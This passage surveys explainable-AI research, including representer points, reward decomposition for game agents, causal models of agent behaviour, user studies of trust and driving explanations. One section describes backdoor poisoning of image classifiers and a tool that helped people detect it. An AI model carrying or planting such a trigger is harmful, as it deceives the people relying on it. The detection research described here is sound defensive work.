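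As in the BBN team's explanations, the score for each class is a weighted sum of the features that reach the last layer. Yeh and colleagues train the network to reduce its average error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights in that layer. When training has settled, a small change to these weights no longer lowers the total, because the pull of the errors exactly balances the pull of the penalty. It follows that the weights are themselves a weighted sum of the features of the training images. The score for a new image can then be written with one term for each of the n training images:

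s = α₁(f₁ · f) + α₂(f₂ · f) + … + αₙ(fₙ · f).

Here f and fᵢ are the feature lists of the new image and training image i, and fᵢ · f measures their similarity. The importance αᵢ equals −1/(2λn) times the rate at which the error on image i changes with its score. With the usual error measure for classifiers, αᵢ is proportional to the label (1 if the image belongs to the class, 0 if not) minus the probability the network gives. A training image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty has almost no importance, while a difficult or mislabeled one has a lot.

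For example, suppose the network assigns "antelope" a probability of 0.6 for a training image labeled "antelope" and 0.3 for one labeled "elephant". Leaving out the constant 1/(2λn), the images' importances for "antelope" are 0.4 and −0.3. If a new photograph has a similarity of 5 to the first image and 6 to the second, they contribute 2.0 and −1.8 to its antelope score. Yeh and colleagues call the first kind of image excitatory and the second inhibitory.

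They used inhibitory images to investigate a classifier's errors on 181 test photographs of antelopes. It mislabeled 15, including 12 as deer. The same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory examples for all 12. Each showed an antelope with another animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, and was labeled as the other animal. Training on them had lowered the antelope score for similar scenes. An engineer could remove these images or give them several labels, but would not learn to do so from a saliency map of the antelope.

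The main alternative was influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test image would change if a training image counted for more or less. On one collection of small photographs, calculating them took an average of 267 seconds per test image, while representer points took 0.1 seconds, after about seven seconds of preparation for the whole network. For more than 30% of the test images, influence functions gave every training image a value of zero, so the training images could not be ranked.

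Yeh and colleagues also switched the labels on 40% of the training images for a classifier that told cars from horses. Checking the images in order of importance found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and the corrected classifier was more accurate.

Representer points are fast to compute, but *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that they depend only on the features that reach the final layer, while influence functions use the whole model. Representer points can therefore identify a training image that the last layer treats as similar, but not how the earlier layers learned the features that make it similar. Yeh and colleagues, as machine learning experts, found the antelope result "deeply useful", but they did not test whether other people could use the method.

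### Finding poisoned classifiers

Training data can also contain deliberate errors. In a backdoor attack, someone alters part of the data so that the classifier works normally unless a picture contains a certain mark, called a trigger. It then gives the answer the attacker chose. Carnegie Mellon's researchers worked on detecting these "poisoned" classifiers with TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

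Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, tested a tool that displayed pictures altered to bring out what a classifier responds to, which a person then inspected for suspicious patterns. Fifteen people with a basic knowledge of machine learning each judged whether 50 classifiers were clean or poisoned. Those with the full tool were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for a simpler version and 52% for saliency maps of clean pictures. The saliency maps were unlikely to help, because they can only mark parts of a picture, and clean pictures don't contain the trigger.

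Each group had only five people, and the classifiers came from the simplest of the TrojAI collections that Sun and colleagues used. According to Turek, a person with the tool also did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. He recommended that automated systems screen classifiers first and people make the final decision. That comparison is now old, and the tool's users were closer to developers than to the analysts DARPA had in mind.

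### Exact answers from a probabilistic model

The Dallas team built software that recognized what cooks were doing in videos. A neural network predicted labels for each frame, such as "wash", "carrot" and "sink". A probabilistic model then corrected the predictions, using what it had learned about which labels occur together and in what order. This second model also produced the explanations.

A user might want to know how likely it is that a frame shows a carrot, or which combination of labels is most probable. The system has 35 labels, each either present or absent, so there are 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, possible combinations. In an unrestricted model, calculating the probability of a carrot could mean adding up the probabilities of the half that include one. Programs often estimate such sums from random samples, so the explanation may differ from what the model implies.

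A tractable model has a structure that keeps the exact calculation short. The Dallas system used a cutset network, which first splits the possibilities into branches according to a few labels, like a decision tree. Within each branch, every remaining label depends directly on at most one other. Suppose "wash" has a probability of 0.6, and "sink" and "carrot" depend only on "wash":

| | If washing | If not washing |
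|---|---|---|
| Probability of "sink" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "carrot" | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The overall probability of "sink" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The program can ignore carrots, because the probabilities of a carrot and of no carrot add up to 1 in either case. To find the most probable combination, it picks the more probable option for each label instead of adding the options' probabilities. Washing a carrot in a sink has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.378, and the best combination without washing has 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.252. The computation grows roughly with the size of the network rather than doubling with every new label.

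The answers are exact for the model, but the model may still be wrong about the video. Connecting frames over time can make exact calculation slow again unless the designers restrict the connections. The neural network that supplies the first guesses also remains unexplained.

### First impressions of the cooking software

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, tested how people used this software. They asked 110 students to check whether a kitchen's staff followed its rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students could watch 30 videos and search them for an action, object or place. About half also saw explanations: the relevant video segments, the three most likely combinations of labels, and the system's confidence in each label.

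Four of the rules involved things the software recognized well, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. Some students began with the first group and others with the second.

Students who saw the strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules. Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led these students to rely too much on the software. Students who saw the weaknesses first were more careful and made fewer mistakes, but they underestimated how well the software recognized the things it was good at.

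Explanations did not correct either impression. They had no significant effect on students' mistakes or the time they took, although students who had explanations needed fewer searches. Students correctly predicted whether the software would match a frame to a search 59.9% of the time with explanations and 60.1% without. But those with explanations were more confident in their predictions, much as people in the psychological studies overestimated how well they understood a zipper.

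The study inferred overreliance mainly from the mistakes, and its participants were students working for course credit. But the result may be worse for experts. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) connects it to an earlier experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan, in which people who knew the subject kept a lower level of trust after a bad start, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system. DARPA's intended users were experts in their tasks, so the order of cases in their training could matter a good deal.

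### Simpler models that imitate deep ones

Texas A&M used mimic learning, in which a simpler "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a deep "teacher" network. The steps are:

1. Train the teacher on labeled examples.
2. Run it on the examples and record the probabilities it gives.
3. Train the student to match those probabilities instead of the original labels.
4. Use the student's structure to work out which inputs mattered.

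Suppose a news story is labeled "fake" and the teacher gives it a 0.7 probability of being fake. A student trained on the 0.7 learns that the story is a borderline case, which the label doesn't show. Mimic learning fits one student for all cases, while LIME fits a new approximation around each case. Rudin's objection applies to both, since an approximation can match the original model's answers for different reasons.

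The team had already built XFake, a detector that explained its judgments of news items with important words, linguistic features and supporting examples (*XFake*, 2019). For a later system, described in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), Mohseni, Yang and colleagues collected 4,638 headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes and about 30,000 related articles. Their student model consisted of 60 decision trees, too many to read easily, so the interface showed how much the headline, the articles and their sources had each contributed.

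The student was one of four models whose scores the system averaged. The others highlighted important words, sentences and articles. Mohseni and colleagues combined the models to get different types of explanation, but this apparently made the system slightly less accurate. It was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best single model.

They then had people review news stories and decide whether to share them, report them as fake or skip them. One group worked without AI, and another saw the detector's verdict and its confidence. Three more groups also saw explanations: highlighted words, the importance of articles and sources, or both.

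Explanations did not improve people's performance on the news task, but Mohseni and colleagues report that the explanations helped participants form a suitable mental model of the detector and adjust their trust to its limitations. This partly supports the claim in the title. A user who sees that a verdict depends on an irrelevant word has good reason to trust the verdict less, but still has to find out whether the story is true.

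### What the explanations helped people do

The studies had mixed results on whether explanations make people more cautious. Rutgers's saliency maps and Texas A&M's explanations led users to question the software, while the Dallas explanations made users more confident without making them more accurate. The content of the explanations may partly account for the difference, since a map or a highlighted word can look obviously wrong, but a list of detected objects with confidence scores looks authoritative even when it contains mistakes.

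Examples helped people anticipate correct answers in unfamiliar categories, and saliency maps helped them anticipate errors. Neither the Dallas nor the Texas A&M explanations made people better at the task itself. Carnegie Mellon's tool for finding poisoned classifiers produced the clearest practical gain, in a task that consisted entirely of inspecting the model. Representer points also suited people who could correct the training data.

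Distillation, the general technique behind mimic learning, is the most widely used of these methods in 2026, but mostly for purposes other than explanation. Developers train small language models on the outputs of large ones because small models are cheaper to run, and the small models are usually still neural networks that people can't interpret. Researchers also continue to trace the outputs of language models to training data, more often with descendants of influence functions than with representer points. Tractable models, now usually called "probabilistic circuits", remain an active research field, while Bayesian teaching is still a more specialized academic method. Researchers now also apply the first-impression result to AI systems that learn from their users' corrections, because a user who trusts such a system too early may fail to correct it.

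## Explaining game-playing agents, 2017 to 2021

A classifier only labels the input it is given, but an agent also chooses actions for the rewards it expects later. The Oregon State team tried to explain these choices by splitting the agent's predicted rewards by type. The Charles River team changed the game to find out what the agent reacted to. Both teams came to suspect that the difficulty came from the agents as well as the explanations.

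### Splitting an action's value by type of reward

According to Gunning and Aha, Oregon State first planned to explain programs in which the programmers would label the types of reward in the agent's environment. The team's first large study tested reward decomposition, a method that bases explanations on such labels.

Many agents learn to estimate the total reward they will collect if they take action a in situation s and keep playing, with later rewards counting for less. This estimate is written Q(s, a), and the agent takes the action with the highest value. If attacking one fort has a value of 75 and attacking another has a value of 30, a user can tell which attack the agent ranks higher, but not what gains or losses it predicts from each.

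Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game called 4-Towers, in which a tank must attack an object in one of four quadrants. They sorted the points into six types and trained a separate network to predict each one. The value of an action is the sum of the six predictions:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a).

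Suppose the tank can attack a large enemy fort or a small one, and the networks make these predictions:

| Reward type | Attack large fort | Attack small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 60 | 35 | +25 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 40 | 90 | −50 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −10 | −45 | +35 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −5 | −35 | +30 |
| Town or city damaged | −8 | −12 | +4 |
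| Town or city destroyed | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Total | 75 | 30 | +45 |

The agent attacks the large fort. It would earn more for destroying the small one, but it predicts that it would lose friendly forts later if it did.

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the last column a "reward difference explanation". A shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the only disadvantage is 50 points. No single advantage is that large, but the two for friendly forts add up to 65, so the explanation would include only those two.

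The 4-Towers interface displayed the predictions as bars. Unlike many saliency maps, the bars are certain to reflect the agent's decision, because the agent decides by adding up the same numbers. But they don't show why a network predicts 35 points of damage, and the designers have to choose the reward types before training the agent.

The reward bars also revealed an error in the agent's predictions. The agent predicted large penalties for hitting friendly forts even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training, it had sometimes acted at random to explore the game, and some of its random shots had hit friendly forts. The training method included the penalties for these accidents in the agent's predictions, which didn't change after the random shots stopped. Eight study participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed this "paranoia".

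### The 4-Towers study

Anderson and colleagues also made a saliency map for each bar. Their software changed one property of an object, rather than covering pixels, and measured how much the prediction changed. For example, it turned a friend into an enemy or changed an object's health by 30%.

The researchers then recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end of the two-hour session, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

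Only the group that saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who saw bars did better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The difference for saliency maps was smaller and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.086). About half of the people who saw bars also saw maps, and vice versa, so the pooled results do not show how well either works alone.

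The scoring may have favored participants who saw the bars. One of the four basic ideas, each worth 25% of the mark, was that the agent aims to maximize its score. The researchers had introduced the bars to participants as the AI's prediction of its future score, which nearly states that idea. Of the 46 people who mentioned the aim, 36 had seen the bars.

No group was clearly better than the others at predicting the agent's decisions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve over the session. Everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong about the tenth decision, which depended on the tank's own health. The saliency maps could reveal that. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so they had little need for explanations there.

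At three decisions, the people with both kinds of explanation made the worst predictions and the people with neither made the best. In one case, a person without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a person with both tried to consider everything on the screen and guessed wrong. People with both kinds also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. SRI had found a similar problem when it gave people every explanation of its question-answering system at once.

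### An agent that looks ahead

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how these results changed the team's direction. The team suspected that people could not form a coherent mental model of an agent that had no coherent model of its own. The 4-Towers agent was "model-free", meaning it estimated the value of each action without predicting what the game would look like afterward. The team therefore built a "model-based" agent, which learned to predict the next state of the game and used those predictions to plan.

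The new agent played Tug of War, a custom game in StarCraft II. Two AI players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march down one of two lanes toward the enemy's base. Each of the three kinds of soldier is effective against one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. The game lasts at most 40 rounds.

In each round, the agent ranks its possible purchases and keeps the 20 best. For each of these, it considers the opponent's 10 most promising replies and predicts the resulting state of the game. It then looks one round further with fewer options and estimates its chance of winning from each state it reaches.

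The agent chooses by assuming that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. Suppose that buying marines gives the agent a 55% chance of winning if the opponent buys banelings, which beat marines, and an 80% chance if the opponent buys immortals. Buying immortals gives it a 65% or 85% chance, depending on the reply. The agent compares the worst cases, 55% and 65%, and buys immortals.

The tree of purchases, replies and predicted states was a record of how the agent chose, much like MYCIN's printout of its rules. The full tree was far too large to read, so the interface displayed a small part of it. A neural network estimated the chances of winning at the ends of the branches. One user asked where these percentages came from, which the tree did not show.

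In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested the tree with 22 students who knew strategy games but not AI. Half could explore the predicted future. The other half saw only the current state, the possible purchases and their values, which is all a model-free agent could have shown. The researchers counted the statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations.

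| Type of statement | Values only | Tree of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a flaw | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 people with the tree made at least one such statement, compared with 5 of the 11 without it. When reporting flaws, people who saw only values questioned the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend all its money. People with the tree could compare a prediction with what happened next, and one reported that the agent had predicted the wrong number of marines.

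Both groups saw the same agent, which weakens the result as evidence for model-based agents. Dodge and colleagues hid the rest of the tree from the second group. This kept the agent's actions the same, but it meant the study compared a longer explanation with a shorter one, and people who see more have more to comment on. The study also didn't measure whether the extra statements led to better decisions about when to use the agent.

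Ten of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived only moved the tree around or zoomed in, so they saw only the branches the designers had chosen to display. In an earlier study with 11 people, some were certain from the tree that the agent had a long-term plan to destroy a particular base, although it looked only two rounds ahead.

### After-Action Review for AI

The researchers also noticed that each person had to work out their own way to go through the explanations. They looked for an existing procedure and settled on the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s for discussing training exercises. The review also suited DARPA's scenario, in which a drone operator receives the explanation after the mission.

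Their version, After-Action Review for AI, has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the rules of the game and of the review.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The user says what should happen next.
4. The user watches the agent and describes what happened.
5. The user says why it happened, with the help of the agent's explanation.
6. The user says what the agent should have done differently.
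7. After the last decision, the user sums up what the review has taught her about the agent.

Users repeat steps 3 to 6 for each decision. As in the methods the psychology team favored, they explain the agent's behavior themselves before and after they see the agent's explanation.

In *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether the procedure helps people find flaws. The 65 participants knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. All saw the same explanations of two decisions, which contained ten errors in the agent's reasoning. For example, the agent predicted that one building would produce two immortals in a round, which the rules don't allow. It also put its chance of winning above 99% with one purchase and at 0.1% with a nearly identical one.

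| | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a listed error | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The first two differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), and the third is less certain (p = 0.046). People who report more problems usually also raise more false alarms, so the rise in the share of correct reports is encouraging.

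Khanna and colleagues write that people who used the review were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular error. This figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference if it is read as a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 40% of one group and 10% of another find an error, the odds are 40 to 60 and 10 to 90, which gives an odds ratio of 6, but people in the first group are only four times as likely to find the error. On average, people who used the review found about three times as large a share of the errors as people who didn't.

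Participants who used the review also spent significantly more time on the task. They had to finish checking one line of the agent's reasoning before moving to the next, and could label each problem, while the others moved around freely. The study can't separate the effects of the questions, the order of work, the labels and the additional time. The errors had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in pilot tests rarely noticed them. Even so, participants who used the review missed more than three-quarters of the errors. A test pilot would need much longer than a two-hour session to approve an agent this way.

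Both groups had the explanations, so the study measured the benefit of a procedure for using them, not how much the explanations themselves helped. It is still one of the clearer results on DARPA's question "When do you fail?", because participants had to find particular errors rather than just feel that they understood the agent. Alan Fern, who led the technical side of the work, said in AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) that the results had impressed DARPA, which extended the team's funding by a year.

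### A causal model built from experiments

Charles River Analytics and its partners at the University of Massachusetts and Brown University left the agent as it was and experimented on it. Their approach, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), builds a separate model of what causes the agent to act as it does. It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose concepts that a user would recognize, such as the position of an enemy.
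2. Change one of them in the game while keeping everything else the same.
3. Record whether the agent acts differently.
4. Repeat this for many situations and concepts, and fit a causal model to the results.
5. Use the model to find changes that would have led the agent to act differently, and present them as an explanation.

The second step separates causes from coincidences. Suppose an agent turns west in 80 of 100 situations in which an enemy is ahead. It might be avoiding the enemy, or there might be more points to collect in the west. The researchers remove the enemy from the same 100 situations and run the agent again. If it turns west only 20 times, the enemy accounts for a difference of 60 percentage points. If it still turns west 80 times, the enemy was irrelevant.

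The result would be a counterfactual explanation, such as "The agent went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there." Such an explanation also answers Miller's question of why the agent did one thing rather than another.

The concepts have to match the way people think. A user might want to know whether a vision system would have detected a pedestrian if the pedestrian had worn brighter clothes, but the system's only inputs are pixels. The causal model therefore uses clothing color, height and position as inputs.

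Even an accurate causal model doesn't determine which explanation to give, because many different changes could have reversed a decision. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* illustrates this with a philosophers' example in which flowers die because nobody waters them. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the Queen of England had. People blame the gardener, whose job it was to water them, but the team had no general method for getting software to make that distinction.

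### Why the Amidar agent had no reasons to give

The team first tried its approach on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of paths, marking them as visited while avoiding enemies. They chose it after spending a week playing and rating video games from the 1980s. They trained an agent with DQN, a standard method that learns action values, until it regularly finished all or most of the first level. The agent seemed to play cleverly, sometimes heading toward an enemy and turning into a side path at the last moment.

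But CAMEL could not produce sensible explanations of these moves. The agent did not react consistently when the researchers removed an enemy or marked part of the board as visited. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent rather than their software.

The researchers tested the agent on slightly altered versions of the game that had fewer enemies or none, had some paths already marked, or put the player in a different place. None of these changes should have made the game much harder, and removing the enemies should have made it easier, but the agent's score fell sharply in every case. It had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met, but had not learned a rule such as "avoid enemies". The researchers compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what the character would do in another scene.

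Particular patterns of pixels caused the agent's moves, but no general reason involving enemies and paths explained them. A program that wrote plausible reasons could easily have produced the explanation that the agent turned to dodge an enemy, and a user watching the game would probably have believed it. CAMEL's failure to find a consistent reason was more useful because it led the researchers to a serious flaw that was not apparent from the agent's score.

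The team then tested agents in seven environments. Every training method produced agents that did well in the environment they had trained in but poorly when the researchers changed it even slightly. More varied training helped. The researchers trained agents on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a game designed to generate many different levels. An agent trained with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, then succeeded in 90% of new levels, compared with 80% for DQN.

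In CartPole, an agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The researchers tested three agents from a much wider range of starting positions than they had seen in training. PPO kept the pole up for 500 steps in 92% of the tests and DQN in 82%. MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and plans ahead, kept the pole up for 50 steps most often but ranked between the other two at 500. The team had let it plan only 50 steps ahead because planning further took too much computing power.

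These tests support the idea that an agent needs varied training before anyone can describe its behavior in general terms. But they measured only performance, so they don't show that the PPO agents were easier to explain. Oregon State's model-based agent planned ahead and still predicted soldiers that could not exist, so planning alone doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

### Learning when to use an AI helper

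The Charles River team wanted people in its main user study to decide when to rely on an agent. Its first StarCraft II scenario was too complicated, because users had about an hour with the explanations and that was not enough to learn how a sophisticated agent would behave in all possible situations.

In the simpler version, ten marines in two groups of five defend a supply depot against waves of three enemies. The player can command both groups or hand one to the AI. The player earns 20 points for each marine who survives and up to 100 for the condition of the depot. Controlling both groups is hard because the player has to divide attention between them.

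The researchers deliberately made the AI fail in about a third of the waves. For example, it might stop shooting and walk toward the enemies whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and an odd number of marines. The explanation interface replayed a game and let the user select any action to see what the AI had done and which factors had caused it.

After receiving the explanations, participants understood the AI better and scored higher when playing with it. They got better at choosing when to use it and learned to work around its weaknesses. Some, for example, moved their own marines to draw enemies out of the part of the map where the AI would fail. Users neither accepted nor rejected the AI altogether, which is the kind of appropriate trust DARPA wanted.

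The team designed the study to give the explanations a good chance of succeeding. The planted failures followed fixed rules about positions and numbers of soldiers, which the causal model could express and users could remember. The Amidar agent's failures followed no such rules. An experimenter also guided people through the interface, had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad behavior. This instruction may have contributed as much to the improvement as the explanations did. The team's account does not give the number of participants either.

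The lesson was probably necessary, because the players' first impressions were often wrong and hard to change. They had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and expected the AI to behave like the carefully designed opponents in commercial games. After a few failures, some decided the AI was "terrible" and didn't want to use it. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. One thought the AI was "scared of the big enemies". People also credited the AI with complex tactics when it was only attacking the nearest enemy.

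### Saliency maps for agents

Oregon State and Charles River researchers also disagreed about how much a saliency map can explain about an agent. Two members of the Oregon State team, Fern and Jonathan Dodge, had worked on saliency maps for Atari games with Sam Greydanus and Anurag Koul. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), they blurred a small patch of the screen, ran the agent again and measured how much its scores for the possible actions changed. The patch's importance is half the sum of the squared changes. If blurring the ball changes the scores for moving left, staying and moving right from 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 to 1.0, 0.5 and 1.1, the ball's importance is ½ × (1² + 0² + 1²) = 1.

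They tested the maps on 31 students with Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. One agent had learned to play normally, and the other had learned to rely on green dots added to the screen that showed the right move. The students watched videos of both agents, first without saliency maps and then with them.

Before seeing the maps, 21 of the 31 students thought the second agent was mainly watching the ball, but afterward 21 said it was watching the dots. Eighteen then correctly chose the normal agent as having the more robust strategy, and many said they had changed their minds. The maps revealed a flaw in the second agent that was not obvious from its play, although a second viewing may have helped a little, since everyone saw the videos in the same order.

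In 2019, David Jensen of the Charles River team and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts, Akanksha Atrey and Kaleigh Clary, found that researchers' explanations based on saliency maps were often subjective and impossible to disprove. A bright patch over a gap in the Breakout wall, for example, might suggest that the agent has learned to aim for gaps. To test this, a researcher could move the gap and check whether the agent still responds to it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it.

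*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* cites earlier work as evidence that experiments on pixels can mislead people who reason about objects. Blurring the ball in a game, for example, shows that the agent reacts to those pixels, but not what it would do if the ball were somewhere else.

The students' success does not refute this criticism, because relying on the dots was a simple flaw and the map highlighted them directly. In a more complicated case, a user could form a hypothesis from the map and then change the game to test it. Oregon State's maps for 4-Towers were a partial step in this direction because they were made by changing whole objects, but users still saw only a map and could not run their own experiments.

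### Later work on explaining agents

Researchers still use reward decomposition, often with other methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six such combinations, including one from Oregon State. The survey also reviews methods that explain an action by its expected outcome. Of these, 16 describe the situations the agent expects and 10 describe the rewards. Oregon State tried both approaches, first with reward bars and then with the tree of predicted states.

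Newer work also suggests that studies like 4-Towers may have missed some effects of explanations by counting each prediction as either right or wrong. In *Loss in Value* (2025), Hamid, Dodge and colleagues measured how far off each prediction was. Their agent plays an expanded form of tic-tac-toe and scores each move as its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. If the agent chooses a square scored 40, a user who predicted one scored 38 has an error of 2, and a user who predicted one scored −10 has an error of 50, although both were wrong. A user who predicted a different square with the same score as the agent's has an error of zero.

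The study compared two versions of the agent's explanations, using 69 people and 17 predictions. Counting right and wrong answers showed a noticeable difference between the versions on only one prediction, while the new measure showed differences on six. Hamid and colleagues saw most of these differences in charts of the results, so the differences are better treated as leads for further study than as firm findings.

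One version included a list of the five moves the agent had rated highest on its previous turn, and the list was popular. It helped with three of the six predictions, when the game was continuing much as before. In the other three, the last move had changed the course of the game, and people who had seen the list predicted worse because they kept choosing from it.

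## Explaining self-driving cars, drones and robots, 2017 to 2022

In most of the game studies, people watched an agent and tried to predict or criticize its moves. The Berkeley, PARC and UCLA teams studied cars, drones and robots that a user might have to correct, choose between or direct. Few of these were physical machines. One UCLA robot opened real medicine bottles, but Berkeley tested its driving software on recorded video and in a simulator, and PARC's drones and a later group of UCLA robots existed only on a screen.

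### Tying a car's reasons to what its software used

Berkeley's driving software learned by imitating people. Its controller, a neural network, receives the latest frames from a camera behind the windshield and data on the car's motion, then predicts how much a human driver would accelerate and change course.

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues wanted explanations of a car's actions to be based on its controller's internal state. Some of them had worked on Berkeley's bird sentences, which only had to fit the photograph and the label. They called explanations that merely justify an action "rationalizations", and argued that these might make passengers more willing to accept a self-driving car but would be less useful for understanding what causes its behavior.

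Their method links the written reason to the parts of the picture that the controller uses:

1. The network divides the picture into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and computes a list of features for each.
2. The controller gives each region a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the controller makes its prediction from the weighted sum of the features.
3. A second network takes the features and the controller's predictions over a stretch of video and writes a description with a reason, such as "the car slows down because the light is red".
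4. During training, a penalty pushes the second network to give weight to the same regions as the controller.

The penalty for each frame is proportional to

D = α₁ log(α₁/β₁) + α₂ log(α₂/β₂) + …,

where αᵢ is the controller's weight for region i and βᵢ is the second network's. Suppose the controller puts 0.8 of its weight on a traffic light and 0.2 on everything else. If the second network does the same, D is zero. If it divides its weight equally, D is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If it puts only 0.2 on the light, D rises to 0.83.

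A region with no weight cannot affect the controller's prediction, so the link keeps the second network from relying on parts of the picture that the controller did not use. But a region can have a high weight and still have little effect on the prediction. Kim and colleagues knew this and suggested testing which regions change the prediction, but left that for later work.

They also needed examples of reasons to train on, so they built a dataset, BDD-X, from 6,984 videos of people driving in the United States, each about 40 seconds long. Workers on Mechanical Turk who knew US driving rules imagined that they were driving instructors. They marked when each action began and ended, and wrote in separate boxes what the driver was doing and why. One wrote that the car was moving into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". In total, the workers annotated more than 26,000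 actions in 77 hours of video.

These workers did not know what the driver had been thinking, and the controller produced no explanations of its own. The second network therefore learned to give the reasons an observer would give, while the penalty steered it toward the right part of the picture. If that part contained both a red light and a stopped car, the network's sentence could still name the wrong one.

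Three judges rated the reasons for 250 clips. At least two accepted the reason for 66.0% of the clips when the researchers used the penalty and for 64.0% when they left the two networks unlinked, a difference of five clips. The rate was lowest, 62.4%, when the second network had to use exactly the controller's weights. The penalty's advantage was clearer on an automatic measure of similarity to the human-written reasons, 69.5 to 62.0, though part of that gain came from making the controller concentrate on fewer regions.

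Neither measure shows whether a stated reason matched what the controller actually relied on. One clip suggests that the link can help an explanation include what the controller used. In that clip, the controller gave weight to the vehicle in front, and the linked networks wrote that this vehicle was moving slowly. The unlinked network did not mention it and wrote that the car was turning right.

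Kim and colleagues also measured a small trade-off like the one in DARPA's chart. Concentrating the controller's attention made its maps easier to read but its driving predictions less accurate. The average acceleration error rose from 2.29 to 2.68 meters per second squared at the setting that gave the highest similarity score, and to 5.02 at the strictest setting.

The BDD-X dataset has stayed in use longer than the software. *X-Blocks* (2026) calls it a benchmark for explainable self-driving vehicles and notes that many studies have used it with models that process both images and text.

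### Taking advice from the user

A passenger reading the 2018 system's explanations might notice that it had misinterpreted the road, but she could not correct it. The software in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) could accept short remarks, such as "pedestrians are in crosswalk", but someone had to make them at the right moment.

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, turned to general rules, such as "if the road is wet, slow down", which the software learns in advance. On a rainy street, it works as follows:

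1. A vision network, already trained to outline objects in street scenes, picks out the road, the cars and the people.
2. A second network writes an observation, such as "the road is wet".
3. A third network turns the observation into a command, such as "slow down".
4. The controller combines the command with the picture and, in some versions, the car's speed, and plans the next three seconds of driving.

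The 2018 system generated its explanation after the controller had made its prediction. Here the controller takes the command as an input, so changing the command can change how the car drives. This connects language to driving more strongly than a penalty on attention does, although the controller also receives the image and may not rely much on the command.

Kim and colleagues took the rules from BDD-X, not from the car's users. They treated each worker's "because" clause as an observation and the matching description of the driver's action as the command.

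The researchers compared the planned paths with the ones human drivers took. A controller that received only four simple commands, such as "turn" or "merge", had a median error of 1.35 meters. The learned rules reduced it to 0.81 meters, and the new vision network to 0.65. Without the car's speed as an input, the errors were 2.28, 2.14 and 1.93 meters, so the rules helped much less. The vision network also made the attention maps more sensible. An older controller gave the most weight to buildings, the road and the sky, while the new one gave the most weight to the road, the car itself and areas for pedestrians.

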